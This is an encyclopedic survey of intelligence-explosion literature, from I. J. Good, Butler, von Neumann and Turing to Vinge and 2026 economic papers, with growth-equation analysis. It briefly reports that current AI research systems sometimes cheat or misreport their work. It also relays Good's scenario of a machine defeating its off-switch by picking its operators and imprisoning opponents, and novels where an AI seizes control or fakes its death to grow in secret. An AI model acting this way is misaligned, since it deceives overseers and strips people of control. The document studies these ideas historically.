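# The literature on the intelligence explosion, from the first papers to the research of 2026

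## The claim and the terms its literature uses

The intelligence explosion is a hypothesized rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines could design machines as well as people can. Each better machine would also be a better designer and would build a still better one, until machine intelligence far exceeded any human's. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a short passage that later authors often quote. Academics took little notice, and for decades people discussed the idea mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops. By 2026 economists were trying to measure the feedback Good had described, and AI companies were reporting how much of their research their own systems carried out.

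### The steps of the argument

As a chain, the hypothesis has four links:

1. A machine matches humans at designing machines.
2. It designs a better one.
3. The better machine does the same, and the step repeats.
4. The gains do not shrink so fast that the process stalls.

Authors who disagree about the intelligence explosion hypothesis often disagree about which parts of it follow from the definitions of its terms and which parts only observation can settle.

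Whether a machine will match human designers is an empirical question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. These systems sometimes cheat, misreport their work, or fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

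Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one such activity, so it follows almost by logic alone that this machine can design a better one. The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the deduction in *The Singularity* (2010). Such a machine can design something more intelligent than the best that humans can design, and since humans designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself.

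That deduction needs a machine that surpasses human designers. Strictly speaking, a machine that only matches them can produce only what they could have produced. Chalmers addresses this by supposing that people will reach human-level AI through an "extendible" method, one that is easy to improve further. A learning algorithm probably qualifies. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes, may not, because making the copy more faithful does not make it cleverer. Chan and colleagues instead rely on the number of AI researchers. They calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ. Both answers are plausible, but they rest on empirical claims.

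The claim that improvement repeats also rests partly on definitions and partly on a substantive assumption. Chalmers marks some of his supporting claims as definitional and one as "substantive". This one, which he calls a proportionality thesis, holds that if a system is significantly more intelligent than its maker, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its maker could create. If that is true for every generation, the sequence of ever better machines follows by mathematical induction. But he also shows how the thesis might fail. If a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever without an explosion, because the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

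Whether an explosion follows then depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which cannot be settled by definition. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that it may not, if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits the loop. Chan and colleagues list the main frictions: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but think it suggests that AI labour could overcome these frictions. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds the required growth assumptions scientifically implausible.

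*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, warns that even if a system gets better at making improvements over a few generations, that does not imply sustained acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues try to test for such acceleration directly. In their model, AI progress accelerates on its own only if each one-point rise on a general index of AI capability raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that this figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

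All four links depend on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that a system can have more or less of. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence", requiring only that some capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself and that a capacity people care about rises with it. This makes the claim easier to state and also narrower, because a runaway gain in programming ability need not make a system wiser. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" from "broad" capabilities, since systems could improve rapidly at optimising AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other work in the economy.

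### What the main terms mean

*Superintelligence* is the usual modern word for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. It has largely replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Chalmers's rough standard is an intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The word refers to a level of ability, however it is reached.

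*Recursive self-improvement* is a possible route to an intelligence explosion. An AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. Authors disagree about what qualifies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, require that the system improve its ability to improve, not just its performance on tasks. They trace this sense to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a first system built to understand and improve its own design. In Ord's sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, while Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly achieved their stronger form.

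An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. Usage varies here too, even between papers from the same month. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. If AI progress ran at ten times its present pace for two years and then settled down, that would be an explosion only in the second sense. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* classifies explosions by what AI has to improve. The first type, a software intelligence explosion, needs only better software. The second also needs better chip technology, and the third needs better chip production as well.

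*Technological singularity* is the loosest of these terms. It generally means a future break in human affairs caused by technology, though authors differ on whether superhuman intelligence is essential to it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings, including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the inflexion point where growth begins to slow. Yudkowsky, in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2007), distinguished three schools of thought, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Zhang and colleagues propose using "singularity" for the end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads to it, and "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism, but much earlier writing does not use the terms this way.

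*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, discusses takeoff under the heading of the intelligence explosion's "kinetics". A fast takeoff could still happen without an intelligence explosion, since human engineers might stumble on a large enough improvement without any self-improvement by the AI.

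The economist Robin Hanson's work shows why these terms should be kept separate. In a 1998 paper, Hanson modelled an economy that can run emulations of scanned human brains on computers. Building a computer then amounts to adding a skilled worker, so the labour force can grow as fast as factories can build computers, and the whole economy doubles within months. Many people would call that a singularity. But Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody in the model is smarter than an existing human, and that the model doesn't address whether smarter agents could invent still smarter ones. A reader can therefore consistently accept Hanson's singularity and reject the intelligence explosion.

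### The growth equation

Much of the quantitative literature packs the chain into one line:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the capability of AI systems, t is time, and k sets the general speed. The growth exponent p determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When A doubles, the rate of progress multiplies by 2^p. With k = 1 and a starting value of A = 1, the equation can be solved by moving everything involving A to one side, which gives dA/A^p = dt, and integrating.

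With p = 1/2, a doubling of capability speeds up progress by only 41%. Integration gives 2√A = t + 2, so A = (1 + t/2)^2. Capability grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes 0.83 units of time, from 2 to 4 takes 1.17, and from 4 to 8 takes 1.66.

When p = 1, the rate of progress is proportional to capability. Then ln A = t, so A = e^t. This is ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 0.69 units of time.

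With p = 2, a doubling of capability makes progress four times as fast. The solution is A = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, for a total of exactly 1. A therefore passes every finite level before t = 1 and is infinite at t = 1. This property of the equation is called a finite-time singularity.

| Time | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
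|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

Halfway to the singularity, the three curves are still close together and would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. Any p above 1 eventually gives a singularity; at p = 1.1 it arrives at t = 10. The strength of the feedback determines the regime, whatever the value of A. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the onset of self-amplification in real systems at a stability threshold, not at any particular level of intelligence. The strength of real feedback can also change over time, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for spurts that accelerate for a while and then run into a bottleneck.

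The notation varies between papers. Ord writes the exponent as r and Sandberg writes it as φ, while Chan and colleagues use r for the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The central estimates they cite run from 1.2 to 1.9. The two meanings of r are easy to confuse because both quantities have a critical value of 1.

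Almost nobody who uses the equation thinks A will become infinite. Sandberg writes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. People who use the equation expect it to stop describing the world before the critical date, partly because capability may have a ceiling. The power law has no ceiling for any value of p, so it cannot represent Chalmers's series of shrinking gains. A modeller who wants a plateau has to subtract a term that starts small and later dominates, as in models of a population that outgrows its food supply.

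Ord adds a reason based on generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but training a model or making a chip takes time. If the case p = 2 advances in steps of one time unit, A takes the values 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on, growing very quickly but remaining finite at every step. Infinitely many rounds could fit into a finite time only if the length of each round shrank towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks highly unlikely.

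The model can still be useful. A curve that fits for only a short time may cover a very large range of capability, and it could predict and explain that period better than an exponential would. Sandberg values such models mainly because they force authors to show their assumptions. The singularity in the equation is a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before t = 1, not a forecast of a date.

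### Where this literature appeared

Good's paper was a chapter in *Advances in Computers*, a series of technical volumes, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 piece on the singularity was an essay. Much of the argument over takeoff took place on blogs and forums, where replies come quickly and objections are often sharp, but no editor makes anyone answer them. Philosophy journals came later. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's argument, and his *The Singularity: A Reply* responded to a symposium of 26 contributions. Philosophy papers are good at identifying the premise an argument depends on, but they offer little data to test it. Economics papers offer data, though often thin, and their results depend on the form of equation the author picked. Company reports hold the most direct evidence. By Anthropic's count, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of the company's research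 and development work on its own in March 2026, with people overseeing it only in broad terms, and 26% by August. Outsiders mostly cannot check such numbers, and the firms publishing them have a commercial stake in how the public reads them. The categories also overlap, since staff of OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the Chan policy paper together with university researchers. When weighing a claim from this literature, it helps to ask which link of the chain it concerns and whether that kind of publication could have tested it.

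## The first statements by von Neumann, Turing and I. J. Good

Several writers before I. J. Good expected machines to overtake people, and the mathematician John von Neumann had described automata that build automata more complex than themselves. Good added the idea that a machine's intelligence is what produces the next, better machine. He developed this idea gradually in publications from 1951 to 1965, and later authors quote the 1965 version.

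### Butler, von Neumann and Turing

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, which had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* much faster than animals had evolved. He concluded that we are "creating our own successors" and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat their domesticated humans kindly, but he recommended destroying every machine immediately.

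In Butler's letter, machines improve because people choose the ones that are useful to them, and this choice plays the role that natural selection plays for animals. Butler knew that machines already helped to make machines, but he wrote that their breeding would "remain always in our hands", and only afterwards granted that they might some day grow reproductive organs of their own. Because his machines design nothing, a cleverer machine does not help to produce a still cleverer one, and machines take ages to reach supremacy.

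Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) comes nearer to the idea of an intelligence explosion. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes a passage in which Butler describes people labouring to make machines "breed better and better" and sees no limit to how far the improvements could accumulate over generations. The same history covers a talk of about 1867 by the young Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics. Marshall imagined a learning machine of wheels and bands that makes slightly varying copies of itself, and the copies best at supplying themselves with fuel last longest. His machine needs no human breeder, but it does not use its intelligence to shape its copies.

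Von Neumann wanted to know how an automaton could make anything as complicated as itself. In lectures of 1948 and 1949, he argued that simple automata produce automata simpler than themselves, but that above some critical size each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He called the process above that size "explosive", nine years before Good used the word. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early writing on AI risk, quotes the lectures.

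Some of the resemblance to Good is only in the wording. Von Neumann used "explosive" to mean that complexity rises from one generation to the next, but he gave no speed in the passage, and complexity is not the same as intelligence. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* interprets the 1949 lectures as a search for the least complexity at which evolution by natural selection can begin. Copying alone did not interest von Neumann, since crystals do it too. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a companion chapter to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he wanted machines that could pass on mutations, as a way to get automata complex enough to solve real problems. Because mutation is blind, an automaton in this scheme can have a better successor without having worked out what would make it better. Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, after von Neumann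 had died and Good had written his monograph.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In his account, machines surpass people by learning rather than by designing successors, so it gives no reason why surpassing people should lead to further and faster advances.

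Good knew Turing well, having worked with him for nearly two years at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and again on computers at Manchester. Von Neumann's influence on Good is harder to establish. Good's 1959 lecture contains both "explosion" and "critical size", but it cites von Neumann only on getting reliable results from unreliable components. The reference list of the 1965 monograph includes no work by Turing or von Neumann.

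### From a book review to a forecast

When Good stated the explosion in 1965, he pointed readers to three earlier works, all his own.

Good's oldest statement on the subject is a review of Douglas Hartree's book of lectures on computing, published in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951) in a journal of the Royal Statistical Society. Hartree had kept an open mind on whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good replied that if future machines could, then machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable program and a supply of random numbers. He suggested that a machine would probably go from a person's intellectual inferior to a superior once it could do its own programming, and that it might become "a modern oracle".

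In the review, Good describes a threshold but does not say that the machine would go on to improve its own programming repeatedly. He therefore gave the review too much credit when he later cited it as a source for the intelligence explosion.

The loop first appears in a lecture that Good gave at IBM in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of the lecture concerns the perceptron, an early neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. On the last page, Good argued that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to design a better one, and an explosion "will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody would need to work. He thought the outcome could be a Utopia or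 human extinction, and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

The lecture also gives a separate argument for a fast transition that does not appear in Good's later statements. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. If so, people would go very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many excellent ones, whether or not any machine designed another. He concluded that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially valuable because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. His guess about usefulness now looks wrong, since the systems Chan and colleagues describe are already useful in AI research, though they don't match experienced researchers.

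A few pages earlier, Good defines learning in a way that comes close to the modern idea of recursive self-improvement. An organisation learns if it changes its procedure in the light of experience so as to improve it. Its method of making those changes is also a procedure, which Good calls type II, and the organisation can improve that as well, "and so on". He uses this hierarchy to speculate about the layers of the cerebral cortex. Good therefore described recursive self-improvement in the stronger sense, getting better at getting better, in 1959, but he did not connect it to his argument about machine designers.

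In 1962, Good started the argument from biology in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of half-formed ideas that he co-edited. He observed that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby. For a small percentage more, they could build one to match the baby Newton, or better. They could then educate that machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

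How long evolution took to reach a stage is weak evidence of how hard that stage is to engineer. Evolution was not directed at producing people like Newton, and a stage that took it a long time may be easy for an engineer, or the reverse. But the evolutionary picture did give Good a reason to think that human intelligence is not a natural stopping place, and his argument depended on that premise.

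In the chapter, this leads to "an explosive development in science". Good defines "explosive" in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition is modest and useful. It compares a rate with past rates, so somebody could in principle check it, and it doesn't require progress to be infinite or to accelerate forever. A few decades of unprecedented progress followed by a plateau would count.

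Good also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control, though he supposed that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

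### The monograph of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* devotes little space to the intelligence explosion. The main text and its appendix run from page 31 to page 82, and Section 2, on ultraintelligent machines and their value, takes four of those pages. The paper discusses the explosion in one paragraph of that section, in a reply to an objection, and in a sentence in the conclusions. The section on cell assemblies, which is about the brain, takes twenty pages.

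Good explained in his introduction why he wrote mostly about designing the first ultraintelligent machine. People would have to design only that one, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he did not presume to guess. He thought people would need to understand more about the brain or about thought to design the first one.

Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons, called a cell assembly, that becomes active as a unit. He added smaller groups, called subassemblies, which different assemblies share. A clue activates the subassemblies connected with it, and these help to activate a whole assembly, which is the memory. Good treated recall as a statistical problem, like finding a document by its index terms. The logarithm of the probability that a memory is the right one equals the logarithm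 of its initial probability, plus a contribution from each clue, plus corrections for interactions between clues. He suggested that the shared subassemblies physically carry those contributions.

Meaning comes in as a way of saving space. Suppose that each proposition can be put in a hundred different wordings, and that the brain links N pairs of propositions. If it stored wordings, each pair of propositions would require 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between wordings, or 10,000N in all. If it stores meanings, N links are enough. The hundred is a pure guess, as Good admits, but the saving is large for any similar number. He even proposed a formula for what a statement means to somebody. For every assembly A that might become active next, take

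log [P(A after hearing the statement) / P(A after hearing that it is false)]

with the person's preceding thoughts and frame of mind held fixed. The whole set of these values represents the meaning. Good compared the statement with its denial, and not with silence, because a comparison with silence would depend on how far the person already believed it.

From this Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast, "ultraparallel" artificial neural network, whose neurons might be linked by miniature radio transmitters. Its designers would not have to solve every problem of semantics, because the network could learn semantics through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and it would be very good with language. Apart from the radios, this is a fair sketch of a modern language model, and it has proved much more accurate than any of Good's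 dates. But it is not evidence for an intelligence explosion, because the argument in Section 2 does not depend on the subassembly theory.

The paragraph improves on the 1959 version in one respect. It replaces the machine that was merely "good enough" with the ultraintelligent machine, which by definition can design a better one. Good gives no similar argument for the explosion itself, which he says would follow "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in 1962 and 1965.

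#### What the machine would be worth

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so he asked what it would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good called this amount a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a megakeynes, or £100,000 trillion. He doubted that anybody would invest more than a millikeynes, £100 million. On these figures, an investment of that size would break even if the chance of success were one in a billion.

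The joke contains a serious argument, that a prize this large justifies a gamble at very long odds. The argument fails if the outcome could be a loss instead, and Good says in the same passage that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might secure humanity's survival or make humanity redundant. If a disaster worth minus one megakeynes is as likely as the success, the project's expected value is zero even before subtracting its cost.

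#### Twice the cost

B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost.

Good's argument depends on this claim, because he uses the doubling to get from a machine that equals people to the ultraintelligent one he needs. He gives no reason for the factor of two. In the 1962 chapter he also asserts, without giving a reason, that an ordinary baby and the baby Newton differ by a small percentage.

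Good's own remarks about brains, if anything, count against the idea that doubling the hardware reliably yields much more intelligence. He reports an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as humans, and adds that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. In 1959 he had noted that the chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as the human one. Yet whales show no visible sign of genius, and chimpanzees do no mathematics. The chimpanzee also allows a reading more favourable to Good, in which a small change in organisation makes a great difference in ability. But nobody can work out the cost of such a change by doubling a hardware budget.

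#### Docility

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because the machine itself would have to teach people how to control it, so it would have to be cooperative before they knew how to make it so. In 1959 Good had instead made the designers responsible for giving the machines the right aim, which is at least something they could work on.

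In his conclusions, Good left out the condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that the machine will be the last invention that people need make "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'".

#### The forecast and the two dates

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He had already changed the date from his earlier guesses.

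| Good's publication | What starts the change | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 review | A machine that can do its own programming | It becomes superior to people | No date |
| 1959 lecture | A machine good enough to design a better one | An "explosion"; machines take over science | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 |
| 1962 chapter | A machine beyond the baby Newton that knows its own construction | Explosive development in science | 1978 |
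| 1965 monograph | An ultraintelligent machine | An "intelligence explosion" | Probably before 2001 |

The 1959 range is roughly 1972 to 1989. It applies to "a really useful" artificial brain and assumes that someone builds one within a hundred years. In 1962 Good allowed that people might have to settle for machines that are fantastically useful for retrieving information but otherwise uninspired.

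Good's monograph *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is cited under both 1965 and 1966, but the text is the same. It began as talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended one in May 1964, and his reference list includes work in press in 1965. The monograph appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, which the publisher's catalogue dates to 1966. Muehlhauser, like most authors who quote the passage, uses 1965, while one online bibliography uses 1966. Virginia Tech's repository gives a 2005 date, but this is the date of the record. The draft dates matter more for the history of the idea because they place the famous paragraph in 1964 at the latest.

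### How much better, and how soon

Even if the machine Good defines existed and could design a better one, an "explosion" would depend on how much better the new machine was and how long it took to design. Good has not yet specified either.

Suppose that every machine is twice as capable as its designer, and that a machine with twice the capability does the same design work in half the time. If the first machine takes one year to design the second, the time for ten rounds depends on how much harder each new design is than the one before.

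| Each new design is | Successive rounds take | Ten rounds take |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as the last | 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, and so on | Just under 2 years |
| Twice as hard | 1 year each | 10 years |
| Four times as hard | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years, and so on | 1,023 years |

In every row the last machine is 1,024 times as capable as the first, and every machine in the sequence satisfies Good's definition. If designs stay equally hard, the sequence has a finite-time singularity, because the total time never exceeds two years, however many rounds there are. If designs become twice as hard each time, capability grows exponentially. If they become four times as hard, capability grows linearly and the sequence takes a thousand years, which is too slow to be called an explosion. Good's premises are consistent with all of these cases. Which one occurs depends on how fast design problems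 get harder, and Good makes no claim about that in any of his statements of the argument. The doubling of cost does not settle the question, because it concerns a single step.

Good's definition also has a gap, because it compares the machine with "any man however clever", one person at a time. Large organisations design computers, using their suppliers and tools built up over decades, so a machine could beat every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than the industry that built it. Good had part of an answer in 1962, when he remarked that machines could communicate so closely that they would act as a single machine, without relying on slow speech as a committee does. Enough machines might therefore outdo an industry, but the number that could be built would depend on the cost of each, which he expected to be enormous.

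The best contemporary objections appeared in the same 1962 chapter as the argument. An editor of the volume added a bracketed paragraph at the end of Good's text, noting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the point holds for any field limited by something other than intelligence. The editor added that human scientists might get useful clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

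Good raised another objection himself in a note. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries do when they grow too large, which would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are. He found other explanations "more acceptable", such as the limit on how large a head a person can carry without becoming top-heavy, but his preference does not show that they are right. A machine would avoid the limit on head size but would still face the organisational problem. R. A. Fairthorne had also warned him privately, by analogy with mechanical engineering, that experiments on artificial neural networks may be very misleading when the number of components is too small.

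Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that there was none. If there was one, he expected the hope of explosive progress to rest on specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way to remove the machines' ceiling.

### From 1966 to 1982

In 1965 Good complained that hardly anybody outside science fiction had made his point, and this stayed true for a long time. His best-known work for the public was also in science fiction, as a consultant to Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

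Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Most of the paper surveys the past and future of computing, which he divided into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. He predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and called for an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the consequences would be so large that it was not too soon to start. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

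In the passages that Muehlhauser reproduces from this paper, Good wrote much more about controlling the machines than the single word "docile". Some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and eventually imprisoned. He concluded that people should watch the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians. He also considered a world in which machines had replaced people but were not conscious. He gave it a value of zero, which he ranked above human societies where most people live in misery. He had still not developed the design loop any further.

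Other writers took up parts of the idea. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that rival nations would be driven to build superhuman machines and let them make national decisions, because a government that restricted its machine would lose to one that did not. Cade expected the process to end in a single authority over the whole Earth. The argument depends on competition between states and on machines that are better than people at policy, but it does not require the machines to improve themselves. Julius Lukasiewicz, in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), echoed Good's opening sentence on the survival of man and doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

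Novelists went further with self-improvement. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the two superpowers race to build intelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself until it controls the planet. The program in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) learns to break into other computers, finds out how to raise its own intelligence, and fakes its death to grow in secret. Novelists decide how fast their machines improve, so these books are not evidence on the question Good had left open.

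Good returned to the subject in 1982, in a discussion of ethical machines. He wrote that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years, and that nobody could rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them. This approach has the same difficulty as the docility condition, because people would be relying on the machine's answers about ethics before they knew whether the machine's own ethics were any good. According to his assistant Leslie Pendleton, Good wrote in an unpublished statement in 1998 that he suspected the machine would lead to human extinction.

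No published critic of the explosion argument has been found from the years between 1966 and 1982. When a commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline complained that it left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for the name of anyone who had criticised the idea before 1993, and nobody supplied one. But Muehlhauser was collecting new ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, so he and his readers could easily have missed a sceptical paragraph in a computing journal. The lack of known critics also does not mean that people agreed. The commenter replied that nobody bothers to rebut an idea until it becomes popular, and this one reached a larger audience only with essays such as Vernor Vinge's of 1993, which quoted Good. Scepticism about thinking machines was common. Good recalled that when Turing wrote his 1950 paper on whether computers could think, most scientists denied that intelligent machinery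 was feasible at all, and people who held that view had no reason to ask what such a machine would design next.

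## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he quoted Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine and credited Good with "the essence of the runaway". Vinge went further than Good by arguing that nobody could prevent the runaway or contain the minds it produced, and that people living before it could not describe the world after it.

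### From a panel in 1982 to a magazine in 1993

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. In January 1983 he described the idea in a 900-word opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, comparing the singularity to the centre of a black hole. Drawing on his work as a science fiction writer, he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) instead gets around the problem by having its characters skip forward past the moment when the rest of humanity disappeared, and they never find out for certain what happened.

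Vinge wrote the essay for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Ohio on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers explain that they wanted "speculative far-term concepts". The same volume includes a proposal for colonising the Milky Way. NASA's name on the cover therefore shows that some of its engineers found the idea stimulating, but not that the agency endorsed the forecast.

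*Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed text that winter as *Technological Singularity* (1993). It omits the abstract, which contained the essay's best-known sentence, that the human era will end shortly after people gain the means to create superhuman intelligence. Vinge also cut a daydream about willing machine slaves with a thousand times their owner's abilities, but the argument is the same. A later reprint, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013), includes notes he added in 2003, some of which change the argument.

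### Where the word came from

Vinge found an earlier use of "singularity" in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster, as if it were heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Authors often treat this as a quotation from von Neumann, but Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's words in the previous sentence and none around this one, so the word could have been Ulam's own.

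Von Neumann and Vinge both expected a future that nobody could foresee, but Vinge thought that von Neumann had in mind ordinary progress going very fast. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of superhuman intelligence, and without it people would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Writers soon blurred the distinction. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character credits Vinge with the idea but describes it as change so fast that keeping up overwhelms people, which is closer to Ulam's report. Ray Kurzweil later popularised the word "singularity" in connection with long-run exponential trends.

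The mathematical sound of the word "singularity" also misled readers into thinking that something becomes infinite. In 1998, replying to a group of commentators that included Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Vinge wrote that he had never meant this. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. A finite-time singularity in a growth equation would be one example, but his argument doesn't depend on one.

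### Four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces link people to computers so closely that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

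Good's explosion needed only the first of these routes. Vinge took their variety as a further reason for confidence, but it is one only to the extent that the routes can fail independently. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. But Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and if those three succeed or fail together, that chance drops to 51%.

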